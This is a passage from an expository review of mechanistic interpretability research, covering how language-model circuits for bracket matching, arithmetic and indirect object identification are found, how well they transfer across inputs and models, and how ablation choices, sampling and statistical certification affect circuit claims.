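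The experiment shows that these models already contained enough information to choose the right token, but not that they contained a general rule for matching brackets. Every prompt used the same template with a different three-digit number, and none needed more than four brackets. A head could do well by recognising four versions of the template, without a procedure that would work for a fifth. The team warns that its synthetic prompts may have exaggerated the benefit. On HumanEval, a general test of coding, strengthening 20 heads raised Llama2-7b's score from 11.6% to 17.1% but changed the scores of CodeLlama and Pythia by less than one percentage point.

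Interference also explains some arithmetic mistakes, but far from all of them. Strengthening 30 heads raised Pythia-6.9b's accuracy on multiplication from 14% to 35%. The same method raised Llama3-8b's accuracy on addition only from 82% to 84%, and GPT-2 XL still got no additions right.

These results limit what a researcher can infer from finding a component that computes the right answer. The researcher also has to measure how often that component determines the output, including on inputs where other components promote a different output. Ablating the component may not settle this, because a model can contain several mechanisms that are each sufficient. In Pythia, strengthening either of two disjoint sets of four heads was enough to solve the four-bracket prompts.

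### Whether a circuit can amount to understanding a principle

Some philosophers think that findings like these can show more than conformity to a rule. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) treat understanding as grasping how things are connected, and they distinguish three levels. A model has *conceptual understanding* if it has features that unify different appearances of the same thing. It has *state-of-the-world understanding* if it connects such features into facts and keeps track of changes. It has *principled understanding* if it stops relying on memorised facts and uses a compact circuit that connects them. The small networks that moved from memorising sums to computing them on a circle fit this third description well.

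Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition partly fits the idea of applying a rule. The model has memorised a table for last digits, but so has a person who adds on paper, and it uses the same entries for sums in many contexts. However, the attribution graph doesn't show that the table and the path that estimates the sum's approximate size together give the right answer for every sum in a stated scope.

It is harder to say whether the bag of heuristics amounts to a principle, because that depends on how compact a circuit has to be and whether a collection of separate heuristics counts as one circuit. Nikankin's team examined 3,200 neurons for each operation. That is far fewer than the roughly 500,000 additions of whole numbers with answers up to 1,000, so the neurons are compact compared with a list of answers, though not compared with the method taught in schools.

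In CodeLlama, a single head handles all four bracket cases, which makes it a better candidate for a compact circuit than the heuristics are, at least within the template. But a model can still give a wrong answer when one of its heads is right, as GPT-2 XL does. Beckmann and Queloz allow for this. They expect such circuits to coexist with cruder heuristics, and they think this affects how far people can trust a model. They recommend asking which mechanisms perform a given task in a given model, rather than whether language models in general understand. On that approach, a model could have principled understanding of a rule and still fail to apply it reliably.

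All the models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that models of different sizes may learn different algorithms, so an account of how these models add is only a hypothesis about how newer models add.

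## Whether a circuit still holds when the inputs change

Researchers usually find a circuit with prompts built from one or two templates, then describe it as the model's way of doing the task. That description is more useful if it also holds for other names, other wordings and longer texts. Many tests of this use a task called *indirect object identification* (IOI).

A typical IOI prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". John is the subject, so the right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023), Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small completes such prompts. Their circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, and they described its algorithm in three steps: find the names, discard any name that appears twice, and output the one that is left. These are the main kinds of head:

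- *Duplicate token heads* attend from the second "John" to the first, which marks the name as repeated. Induction heads provide the same information by another route, with help from heads that attend to the previous token.
- *S-inhibition heads* carry this information to the last token of the prompt and steer later heads away from "John".
- *Name mover heads* attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

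The circuit also includes heads that lower the correct name's logit, and backup name movers that take over when a researcher disables the main ones. With the rest of the model ablated, the circuit kept about 87% of the model's usual preference for the correct name over the other name.

### Failures that an average hides

That 87% compares two averages over many prompts, so high results can cancel low ones. Suppose that in the full model, the right name's logit is 3.5 above the other name's on every prompt. A circuit where this difference is 4 on nine prompts and −1 on the tenth has the same average, so it would get a perfect score even though it picks the wrong name on the tenth prompt.

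In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso scored each input separately using KL divergence, which measures how far the circuit's output probabilities are from the model's. KL divergence is never negative, so errors on different inputs can't cancel. They then examined the worst inputs for three published circuits: the IOI circuit, one for comparing years, and one for completing the documentation of a Python function. The outputs of the IOI and documentation circuits differed greatly from the full model's, even on ordinary prompts for their own tasks.

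These failures count against the explanation, but the model may still answer correctly through components that the circuit leaves out. A search for the worst inputs can refute the claim that a circuit matches the model on every input it is meant to cover. If the search finds no failures, the researcher still has only the usual statistical bound for inputs drawn in the same way as the test sample.

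### When the described algorithm should fail

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Nainani and colleagues used the algorithm to choose new inputs. If GPT-2 small discards repeated names, it should have trouble when both names are repeated, for example when the prompt first mentions that Mary was on the phone and then gets to John and the drink. The model could still do the task on such prompts, and the circuit still worked, using all of its original heads and some additional connections into them.

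The proposed explanation is *S2 hacking*, where S2 is the second mention of the subject. The isolated circuit responds mainly to S2 and very little to the repeated indirect object. This is partly because Wang's team defined the circuit to keep the duplicate token heads active only at S2. With those heads disabled elsewhere, little in the circuit can detect that "Mary" is repeated too. The circuit's success on these prompts is therefore weak evidence that the full model solves them in the same way.

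Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, measured accuracy on prompts that repeat both names. GPT-2 small got 68.4% right, compared with about 99% when only the subject was repeated. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 100% right on both. If a model follows the three-step algorithm, the extra repetition should lower its accuracy. It does in GPT-2 small, but the model still does better than a procedure that discards both names and guesses between them. The description of what the heads compute may therefore be incomplete, even if the list of heads is right.

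### Different circuits that do the same work

Searching for a circuit again on new inputs often produces a different one. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether such differences mean the model is working differently. Each prompt contains five random words, a sixth word, ten distracting words, and then the first five again. The model must output the sixth word. The rule is the same whichever words appear, so the team could vary how common the words were in the model's training text without changing the task. They used four frequency bands, plus a control set that drew words from all four in proportion to their frequency.

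They searched for circuits with ACDC, an automated method that tests the connections between components one at a time. It replaces the value passing through a connection with the value from a corrupted prompt, in which the five repeated words are different. If the output hardly changes, ACDC deletes the connection. They ran it on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using three independent samples from each of the five sets of inputs, which gave 75 circuits.

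Repeating the search within one band changed the circuit almost as much as changing the band. In the largest model, the overlap between two circuits, measured as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either, averaged 38.5% within a band and 36.6% between bands. Two other results made the circuits look specialised. On average, only 27% of a circuit's connections in that model appeared in the circuits for all five sets, and in the four larger models, the circuits for rarer words were bigger.

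The circuits' answers were much more alike than their connections. On average, a circuit was only 2 to 3 percentage points less accurate on other sets of inputs than on its own. Connections found for at least three of the five sets recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Connections found for all five sets recovered much less, only 14% in the largest model. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that the model has several ways to reach the answer, and that small differences in the inputs determine which ones ACDC keeps.

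Circuits transferred better in one direction than the other. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands got 92.1% right on the two more common bands, but circuits from the more common bands got only 71.7% right on the rarer ones. The team attributes this to circuit size, because the circuits for rare words contain most of the connections in the circuits for common words. Circuits for subject-verb agreement also worked well on other bands, but those for rare words were not consistently larger, and the gap reversed in four of the five models.

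Two other tests of shared processing are less convincing than their figures suggest. In the first, the team started from the connections found for all five sets and added what it calls *band-specific* connections. These raised accuracy on other sets by 81% to 97% as much as on the set they came from. But on that original set, they closed the whole gap in accuracy between the shared connections and the full circuit. The additions therefore seem to include connections that several bands share, so it is less surprising that they help on every set.

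The second test was an interchange intervention. In the four larger models, copying the last token's vector from one band to another produced the donor's answer at least 94% of the time, about as often as copying it within a band. These swaps worked best in late layers, where the vector probably already contains the answer. The swaps show that the models represent the answer in the same way for rare and common words, but not that the models compute it in the same way.

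### How the evaluation can inflate a circuit's score

The result also depends on how much of the model a researcher leaves unchanged. A head might send information to 100 later components, while the circuit includes only three of those connections. *Edge-level* evaluation keeps those three and replaces the values on the other 97. *Source-level* evaluation keeps all 100 because the head belongs to the circuit.

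For the connections found for all five sets, source-level accuracy was higher than edge-level accuracy in every model. The difference was 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest, where edge-level accuracy was about 12%. Someone using the looser, source-level test would have concluded that a very incomplete circuit was nearly sufficient. These figures apply only to the shared connections, not to the 75 full circuits.

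The failure to find separate mechanisms is informative only if the method can detect them when they exist. To test this, the team trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt indicates whether the network should copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and use a table it memorised in training. Seven of the networks learned both rules. In six of those seven, ablating the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and ablating the MLPs in the same layers did the reverse.

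In these six networks, circuits for the same rule worked almost perfectly on each other's samples. On the other rule they scored 57.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. Connections specific to one rule did not help on the other. This positive control shows that the method can detect two clearly separate mechanisms. As the team acknowledges, it is much weaker evidence that the method would detect a subtle difference in a pretrained model.

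### When circuits for one task do not transfer

Rai and colleagues found many more transfer failures, using larger changes to the inputs. They first showed why a researcher shouldn't combine all the inputs before searching for a circuit. They made a dataset that was half addition problems and half questions about which object is in a box. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a single circuit found from this mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The circuit from addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the circuit from boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. The mixed circuit was faithful to both tasks because it contained parts of both circuits, with only 2% of its connections appearing in neither.

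These scores measure how much of the model's preference for the right answer a circuit recovers:

score = (circuit's lead − baseline lead) / (full model's lead − baseline lead)

A *lead* is the right answer's logit minus a wrong answer's, averaged over prompts. The baseline is the lead when every component's value comes from a corrupted prompt. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and scores can be above 1 or below 0.

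A transfer test avoids the problem with mixtures by finding a circuit for each kind of input separately, then running each circuit on the other kind. If one mechanism handles both kinds, a circuit that captures it should work on both, whereas if the mechanisms differ, each circuit should lack something required for the other kind. Rai and colleagues tested 136 pairs of variants from four tasks across three models, always keeping the 5% of connections with the highest estimated importance. They counted a transfer as failed if the circuit scored lower than the target variant's own circuit by more than the variation expected from resampling the test prompts.

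The table gives an example of each outcome. The box questions list eight objects in eight boxes and ask what is in one of the boxes.

| Model and variants | Score on A: A's circuit, B's circuit | Score on B: B's circuit, A's circuit | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, repeated sequences: 2-word patterns (A), 4-word patterns (B) | 0.70, 0.71 | 0.82, 0.89 | Both ways |
| Llama, IOI: two names (A), three names (B) | 0.90, 0.98 | 0.98, 0.57 | From B to A only |
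| Llama, boxes: question about the first (A), about the last (B) | 0.97, 0.79 | 0.91, 0.52 | Neither way |

Of the 136 pairs, 43 transferred both ways, 86 one way and 7 neither way. When transfer is one-way, one mechanism may include the other, or the two may partly overlap. Rai and colleagues treat the seven pairs that transferred neither way as their best evidence for different mechanisms. Three of the seven involve replacing the names in IOI prompts with labels such as "Person X" and "Person Y", which prevented transfer in either direction in all three models.

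The detailed results suggest that at least some of these failures may come from which connections the search happened to choose. A circuit can fail to transfer for this reason even if the model uses one mechanism throughout. In Llama, the circuits for the first and last boxes did poorly on each other's questions, but the circuit for the seventh box scored 1.17 on the first and 0.95 on the last, beating the circuits found for those boxes with the same number of connections. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit found on passive sentences scored 0.99 on two-name prompts and 0.80 on labels, compared with 0.93 and 0.84 for the circuits found on those variants. The search had evidently not found the best circuit for each variant.

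These successes don't prove there is only one mechanism either, because the circuit that covers both variants may combine parts of two mechanisms. An independent ablation, like the one in Bayat Makou's control, would be better evidence. If disabling one group of components stops the model from answering about the first box but not the last, and disabling another group does the reverse, the model relies on different components for the two boxes.

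The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Changing word frequency leaves the structure of the prompt unchanged, while Rai's variants change the number of names, the position of the answer or the form of the question. The studies also use different measures. Accuracy depends only on which answer ranks first, so a circuit can lose a third of the model's lead for the correct answer without losing accuracy. Both studies found many circuits that transferred better in one direction than the other. Circuit size can't explain this in Rai's study, where every circuit for a given model had the same number of connections.

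Neither study supports using overlap alone to count mechanisms. In Rai's study, the median overlap was 45% for pairs that failed to transfer in either direction and 54% for pairs that transferred in both. Two circuits from separate halves of the same variant overlapped by only 58%.

### Finding the boundaries from the model

Rai and colleagues propose *data-driven circuit discovery* for cases where researchers do not know which inputs to compare. The method estimates how much each connection matters on each prompt, groups prompts with similar patterns, and finds a circuit for each group. It completely separated prompts from different tasks. For the seven pairs of variants whose circuits did not transfer in either direction, it placed at least 87% of prompts in groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random groups.

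The circuits differed less clearly between groups. In four of the seven cases, different circuits clearly covered different variants, and random groups showed a boundary in two. For the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping. A researcher can use it to find where a circuit might stop applying, but still has to describe each group and test the description on new prompts.

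### Circuit stability as a measure of generalisation

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, proposes using differences between circuits to predict how well a model generalises. Sun gives each connection a number for how much ablating it changes the model's performance, rather than deciding which connections belong to a circuit. The full list of numbers is a *soft circuit*. To compare two parts of a task, Sun ranks the connections by importance in each and calculates the correlation between the rankings, which is 1 if they are identical. *Circuit stability* is the average correlation between parts of the task. If there are several ways to divide the task, Sun takes the lowest average.

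Sun divided addition in Gemma-2-2B into 64 parts according to the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight. At a correlation threshold of 0.6, the soft circuits for these parts formed roughly five families. Sums with a longer first number were in a different family from sums with a longer second number, although swapping the numbers doesn't change the answer. The model's accuracy on the two differed by more than 20 percentage points in some cases. The soft circuits therefore pointed to a real failure to treat the two orders alike, though testing the model on both orders would have revealed it with less work.

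A second experiment shows that high stability is not always desirable. In phi-1.5, a small language model, adding parentheses to expressions such as "not not True" changed the soft circuit and lowered performance by 40%, even though the parentheses did not affect the right answer. When expressions also contained "and", where parentheses can change the answer, adding them also changed the soft circuit, but performance stayed about the same. Sun considers the change in the circuit a failure in the first case and appropriate in the second. However, a general procedure for evaluating expressions could handle parentheses in both cases, so the change alone doesn't show which rule the model applies.

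In a third experiment, asking models to reason step by step made their soft circuits more stable on questions about sport. Sun divided these questions at random, so the parts did not differ systematically. As Sun partly acknowledges, the result therefore measures how much the estimates vary between samples, not whether the model processes different kinds of question the same way.

Bayat Makou's results also call for caution, since circuits with different connections can do the same work. Sun accepts that soft circuits ignore similarities between algorithms, but argues that a model with duplicate mechanisms is more complex and should generalise less well. The three case studies don't separately test this hypothesis about learning. Stability is more useful for choosing where to run transfer tests than for replacing them.

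### From one model to another

A circuit that covers all the inputs in its scope may still be peculiar to one model. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that researchers need to specify what they expect another model to share. Trott distinguishes five kinds of correspondence:

- *Functional*: the other model has components that do the same job.
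- *Developmental*: they appear at a similar stage of training.
- *Positional*: they are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth.
- *Relational*: they interact with other components in the same way.
- *Configurational*: they occupy a similar region or structure in the space of weights or activations.

A claim can hold in one of these ways and not in another. It would be unreasonable to expect a retrained GPT-2 to have an IOI name mover with the same head number, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. It is more reasonable to expect a functional and relational correspondence, in which some head copies the remaining name after earlier heads have marked the repeated one.

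Trott tested the idea on heads that attend to the previous token. The study covered four sizes of Pythia model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds per size and 16 training checkpoints. In all four sizes, strong attention to the previous token tended to emerge after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. It appeared earlier, grew faster and reached a higher peak in larger models. The layers where these heads appeared were less consistent.

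This is good evidence that one simple attention pattern develops predictably within a family of similar models. Trott notes that the pattern is necessary but not sufficient to establish what the heads do, since the study did not intervene on them. The study also doesn't show that the heads work on the same range of inputs in each model. A circuit's scope has to be tested separately in each model, because two models could both have name movers and still differ on prompts with two repeated names. GPT-2 small and Llama differ in accuracy on such prompts.

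### A procedure for mapping a circuit's scope

Together, these studies suggest a way to find out where a circuit holds:

1. State the rule and list changes to the input that it should survive, such as new names, a different order or added text. Include inputs on which rival rules give different answers, because a circuit for the wrong rule can transfer perfectly too.
2. Measure the full model's accuracy on each variant. A circuit can't show that the model applies the rule to inputs that the model gets wrong.
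3. Find at least three circuits for each variant, using independent samples. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least five for models with a billion parameters or more.
4. Run every circuit on every variant, keeping only its selected connections. Compare the results with those of the variant's own circuits, with repeated searches on the same variant, and with random circuits of the same size.
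5. Where circuits transfer both ways, test whether their shared connections are enough. Where they fail, look for another circuit that covers both variants, then use ablation to check whether the model relies on separate components.
6. Examine the worst individual inputs within each variant, then test the proposed scope on a variant that played no part in drawing it.

The amount of computation grows quickly. Ten variants with three circuits each require 30 searches and 300 evaluations, before any checks of the search settings. Bayat Makou's 75 circuits took about 736 GPU-hours, or nearly 10 each, and the largest model had only 1.4 billion parameters. Testing connections individually also takes more computation as models grow. Rai and colleagues counted 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small and roughly a million in the larger models, so they tested connections directly only in GPT-2 small.

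Methods that need less computation estimate the effect of many connections at once from gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes. The circuits they find can be too inaccurate for a transfer test. With the simplest such method, 17 of the 59 circuits that Rai and colleagues evaluated scored below 0.3 on the same kind of input used to find them. A researcher who uses these estimates has to discard such circuits before testing transfer, because a circuit that doesn't explain the network's behavior on the original kind of input can't show where an explanation stops working.

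## How much a circuit finding depends on the analyst and the sample

To find out whether a circuit search works, researchers need networks whose circuits they already know. Nobody knows the full circuit for any task in an ordinary language model, so several teams have built networks that implement algorithms they chose.

### Networks with planted circuits

*Tracr* (2023) introduces a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. One such program outputs, for each character in a string, the share of characters up to that point that are "x". Given "xaxx", it outputs 1, 0.5, 0.67 and 0.75. The compiler puts each step of the program in a particular attention head or MLP, so a researcher knows which component performs each step.

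Compiled networks differ a lot from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and their features never share the same directions. A search method might find every circuit in such a network and still fail on a trained one. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained more realistic transformers to carry out known programs in chosen places. Their procedure is roughly distributed alignment search in reverse, because it fixes the alignment and adjusts the network's weights:

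1. The researchers assign each step of the program to a head or MLP in a new transformer.
2. They train the transformer to give the program's answers.
3. During training, they run the same interchange interventions on the program and the transformer, and penalise the transformer when the results differ.
4. They also swap values in the components that have no assigned step, and penalise any change in the answer.

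Without the fourth step, some networks did part of the computation in components outside the planted circuit. The team continued training until both kinds of swap gave the expected result on every validation example. Of the 86 networks in the collection, 85 implement compiled programs and one implements a simplified version of the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI).

Even a planted circuit is certain only for inputs from the task. The fourth step makes the other components irrelevant on those inputs, but Gupta and colleagues note that these components may still vary on other inputs.

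In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared search methods on the planted IOI circuit. Each method scores every connection by importance, and the AUROC is the chance that a random connection from the planted circuit scores higher than a random one from outside it. For real language models, they instead measured faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and averaged its distance from a perfect score of 1. The table shows some of the results for IOI.

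| Search method | AUROC on the planted circuit (higher is better) | Distance from perfect faithfulness in GPT-2 small (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Patching each connection separately | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Gradient estimate, averaged over changes to the input | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Gradient estimate, averaged over changes to activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Learning which connections to keep | 0.74 | 0.03 |
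| Similarity between vectors, without interventions | 0.71 | 0.42 |

The best AUROC, 0.81, is well above chance but still allows many mistakes. If a circuit contained 10 of a network's 1,000 connections, a connection in the circuit would, on average, rank below about 188 of the 990 outside it.

The methods also rank differently in the two columns. Patching each connection separately gave the most faithful circuits in GPT-2 small but did worse than random scores on the planted circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run this slow method on too few examples, and that testing connections one at a time can miss the effect of removing several together. The columns come from different networks, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is a reason not to treat high faithfulness as proof that a method has found the right components.

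The distance measure also penalizes a method only slightly for failing on small circuits. If a method's circuits recovered nothing until they included 3% of the connections, then recovered everything from that point on, the method would score about 0.03.

### What the ablation removes

Faithfulness also depends on how researchers disable the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identify six choices:

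- what counts as a component, such as a whole layer, a head or a single unit
- whether to replace a component's whole output or only the value on one connection
- which value to insert, such as zero, an average, or a value from another prompt
- whether to do this at every token or only at certain ones
- whether to damage a normal run or repair a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

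They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same set of choices.

The original score of 87% for the IOI circuit came from replacing whole outputs with averages at particular tokens. When Miller and colleagues replaced individual connections instead, the scores rose substantially. When they also treated each token separately, the median was well over 100%, so the circuit favored the right name by more than the full model did. This version of the test most closely matches the circuit that Wang's team had described. Scores fell when they inserted values from another prompt instead of averages and when they ablated at every token, and some combinations of choices gave scores below 0%.

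The result even depends on whether the analyst averages across prompts before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model scores the right name 4 points above the wrong one on one prompt and 1 point above it on another, while the circuit scores it 2 points above on both. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. The second method also gave much higher percentages on the actual IOI prompts.

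Ablations can test different claims, so these differences aren't just measurement error. In the compiled network that calculates the share of "x" characters, one connection carries each token's position to an attention head. Replacing its value with one from another input changes nothing, because the new value carries the same positional information, so the connection seems unnecessary. But replacing the value with zero destroys that information, so the connection seems essential.

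Conmy and colleagues, who developed the search method ACDC, tested three methods for finding circuits. They used the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer but searched with values from other inputs, so the methods seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for the search and the correct answer, all three methods recovered the circuits perfectly in both compiled networks they studied.

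The choice of which values to insert affects how much a circuit can explain about the model's use of a rule such as modus ponens. Suppose every prompt in an analysis contains a conditional, and the researcher inserts values only from other prompts in the set. Those values still carry the information that the text contains a conditional, so the search can leave out the components that detect conditionals. A circuit without them can't explain why the model does or doesn't apply the rule to other kinds of text.

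### Thousands of defensible analyses

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much the conclusion changes when an analyst varies several of these choices at once. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document their systems' general logic. Mahale argues that a circuit is useful for this purpose only if a second competent analyst, working with the same model and software, would report a compatible result.

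Mahale studied GPT-2 small on the IOI task, varying the search method, the ablation, the corrupted prompts, the evaluation metric, the threshold for circuit size, the prompt wording and the sample of prompts. Every option came from published software. One search method crashed, which left 15,840 combinations. In 8,279 of them, no circuit met the threshold. A fixed program turned each of the other 7,561 circuits into a short claim about where most of the circuit lies (early, middle or late layers) and how large it is (sparse, moderate or distributed).

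Two randomly chosen analyses led to different claims 73.2% of the time. The most common claim (41.1% of the total) was that the behaviour depends on a distributed circuit mainly in the early layers. The second most common (28.5%) was that it depends on a sparse circuit mainly in the late layers. The table shows how the rate of disagreement changes when the analyses have more in common.

| Claims compared | Pairs that disagree |
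|---|---|
| Layers and size, all analyses | 73.2% |
| Layers and size, same evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Layers only, all analyses | 57.3% |
| Layers only, same number of connections | 27.1% |
| Layers only, random circuits with the same numbers of connections | 38.2% |

Circuit size explains much of the disagreement. The circuits ranged from 10 connections to 10,000, nearly a third of the model's total. All 2,067 circuits with 10,000 connections led to the most common claim, and they make up about two thirds of its cases. Random circuits with 1,000 or more connections include every head and MLP, and they also led to only one claim. For the largest circuits, the claim may therefore reflect how the program classifies a circuit that contains almost every component. The "early" and "late" claims contradict each other when read alone, but the contradiction comes partly from comparing very different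 kinds of circuit.

The 27.1% figure, by contrast, understates disagreement because it includes the largest circuits, which never disagreed with each other. Among pairs of same-size circuits with 10 to 2,000 connections, 34% to 58% disagreed. Standardising circuit size would therefore reduce disagreement a lot, but not enough to make two analysts' claims reliably agree.

The mix of analyses is another limitation. One of the four evaluation metrics supplied 52% of the surviving circuits, because the threshold rejected almost none of its circuits but at least 63% of those for each of the other metrics. Mahale counted every combination equally, although some are probably better than others, so the 73.2% isn't an estimate of how often two experts would disagree. The study also covers only one model and one task. Mahale plans to replicate it on a 160-million-parameter Pythia model but has not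 yet done so.

Mahale's results seem to conflict with the finding by Bayat Makou's team that circuits with different connections can do the same work. Mahale compared which prompts each circuit answered correctly and found almost no agreement beyond chance (0.015 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because average accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% depending on circuit size. If the choice is between two names, a circuit with 51% accuracy barely beats guessing, and two guessing circuits will succeed on the same prompts only by chance. For very accurate circuits, the score depends on whether they make the same few mistakes. Bayat Makou's team measured whether circuits found with a single search method stayed accurate on other sets of words. Circuits from one method can be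 interchangeable in that sense even if circuits of many sizes from many methods are not.

### Proof rules and tied scores

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers on a task with explicit logical rules, writing the next step of a proof in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Some problems need one rule, such as proving "p and q" from a proof of each part. Others combine rules. To prove "(p and q) or r" without a proof of r, the network must choose the left side of the "or" and then prove the "and". The problems use random names and include irrelevant premises, but the rules stay the same.

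Sheng and Fu compared the circuits of two networks, one of which had 75% of its weights fixed at zero. They ranked the attention heads in each circuit by number of connections and compared the top ten. On successful predictions, the average overlap was 0.666, about what two lists of ten have when they share eight heads. This overlap is not strong evidence of a common mechanism, because many heads had equal scores and the software listed tied heads in a fixed order, which tended to put the same heads in both lists. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028, although the circuits and scores were unchanged.

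A second comparison grouped connections by layer and type. The overlap was 0.163, close to the 0.155 from random draws weighted by score. Neither result shows that the networks use different mechanisms, because two networks can do the same thing with differently numbered heads.

An ablation gave more direct evidence about the rules. For each combined task, Sheng and Fu identified the components in its circuit that were absent from the circuits for the corresponding single-rule tasks. In the network with 75% of its weights fixed at zero, removing these components reduced accuracy on the five combined tasks from 97.5–100% to 29.5–94.0%. Accuracy on the single-rule tasks stayed at 99.5% or higher.

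The network therefore depends on some components to solve combined problems but not to apply the individual rules, although the effect was small on at least one task. Further tests are needed to tell whether these components apply one rule to the result of another or only help to write the longer answers that combined problems require, in which one expression is nested inside another. Testing nested answers that don't require two rules could begin to distinguish these possibilities.

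### Sampling error in a circuit

Two analysts who use the same settings can still find different circuits if they use different prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measured a component's exact effect and found that it varied widely from one input to another. Gradient methods add estimation error to this variation. When a search averages the scores and selects connections, small changes to the data or settings can produce very different circuits.

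Selecting connections by a threshold makes the problem worse. Suppose a connection has an effect of 1 on half of all prompts and no effect on the rest. Its average effect is 0.5, and an estimate from 100 prompts has a standard error of 0.05. A search that keeps connections with an estimated average above 0.5 will include this one in about half of all samples. Using more prompts makes selection more reliable for most connections, but not for those whose true average is exactly at the threshold.

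When Mahale fixed the sample of prompts, the disagreement fell only from 73.2% to 73.1%. This is compatible with the result of Méloux and colleagues, because the other settings still varied and a broad claim such as "early layers" can stay the same even when many individual connections change.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed statistical tests for a circuit that someone has already proposed. Their three strictest tests correspond to three properties of an ideal circuit:

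- *Equivalence*: on a random prompt, the circuit is about as likely to score higher than the full model as to score lower.
- *Independence*: after the researcher removes the circuit, what remains of the model has scores that are statistically independent of the full model's.
- *Minimality*: the circuit contains no unnecessary connections. The test compares the effect of removing each connection with the effect of removing one that the researchers added at random.

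Researchers ran three tests on six published circuits. Two circuits from compiled networks passed all three. A circuit for repeating earlier text passed the tests for independence and minimality, and one for completing Python documentation passed only the test for minimality. The indirect object identification (IOI) circuit and a circuit for choosing a later year failed all three. The published circuits were still far better than random ones, and the researchers could remove 20% of the connections from two of them with little effect.

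Passing one of these tests is limited evidence that a circuit has the ideal property, because the test assumes the property holds unless the data contradict it. A small sample therefore makes passing easier, while a very large one can make a circuit fail because of one trivial connection. The equivalence test also ignores the size of the differences, so a circuit that scores far above the model on half the prompts and far below it on the other half would pass.

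### The cost of certifying a claim

In the preprint *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) start by assuming that a claim about a circuit is false, then run interventions until the evidence against this assumption is strong enough. The researcher can stop at any time, and the probability of ever accepting a false claim is still at most α, whatever the network's true mechanism. They call such a procedure a *certificate*.

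A typical claim is that some set of at most three attention heads carries the answer. To test a set, the researcher replaces those heads' outputs at the last token with their outputs on a donor prompt that has a different correct answer (an interchange intervention), then checks whether the model now gives the donor's answer a higher probability than the original answer. The claim is true if at least one such set passes this test on more than a chosen share of prompt pairs, such as 90%.

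He and colleagues proved that a certificate that is sure to accept a true claim needs, on average, at least this many interventions:

log(1/α) / *D*\*

Here log is the natural logarithm, and *D*\* is the average amount of evidence that one intervention provides against the most similar mechanism for which the claim would be false. If a single set of heads has a true success rate *p* and the threshold is τ, then

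*D*\* = *p* log(*p*/τ) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − τ))

With α = 0.05, log(1/α) is about 3.00. If the true rate is 0.95 and the threshold is 0.90, *D*\* is 0.0514 − 0.0347 = 0.0167, so the minimum number of interventions is about 180. If the true rate is 0.91, *D*\* is only 0.00057, and the minimum is about 5,200. Near the threshold, halving the gap between the true rate and the threshold roughly quadruples the minimum.

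With a true rate of 1 and a threshold of 0.99, the same formula gives a minimum of about 300, which matches the earlier rule for error-free samples.

In practice, certification takes more interventions than the minimum. In a small recurrent network whose best set scored 0.91 against a threshold of 0.90, it took a median of about 22,500. The number of interventions can differ much more between networks. On IOI, the best set of three heads in GPT-2 small succeeded 90.5% of the time, and certifying it took a median of about 94,000 interventions. In another model with the same architecture but different starting weights, a pair of heads succeeded 96.3% of the time, and certifying it took 528.

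These requirements explain why ordinary estimates near a threshold are unreliable. Researchers often measure several candidate circuits on a batch of prompts and report the best one. When a claim was false by half a percentage point, this procedure accepted it 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. The certificate accepted no such claim in 3,600 trials on the language models.

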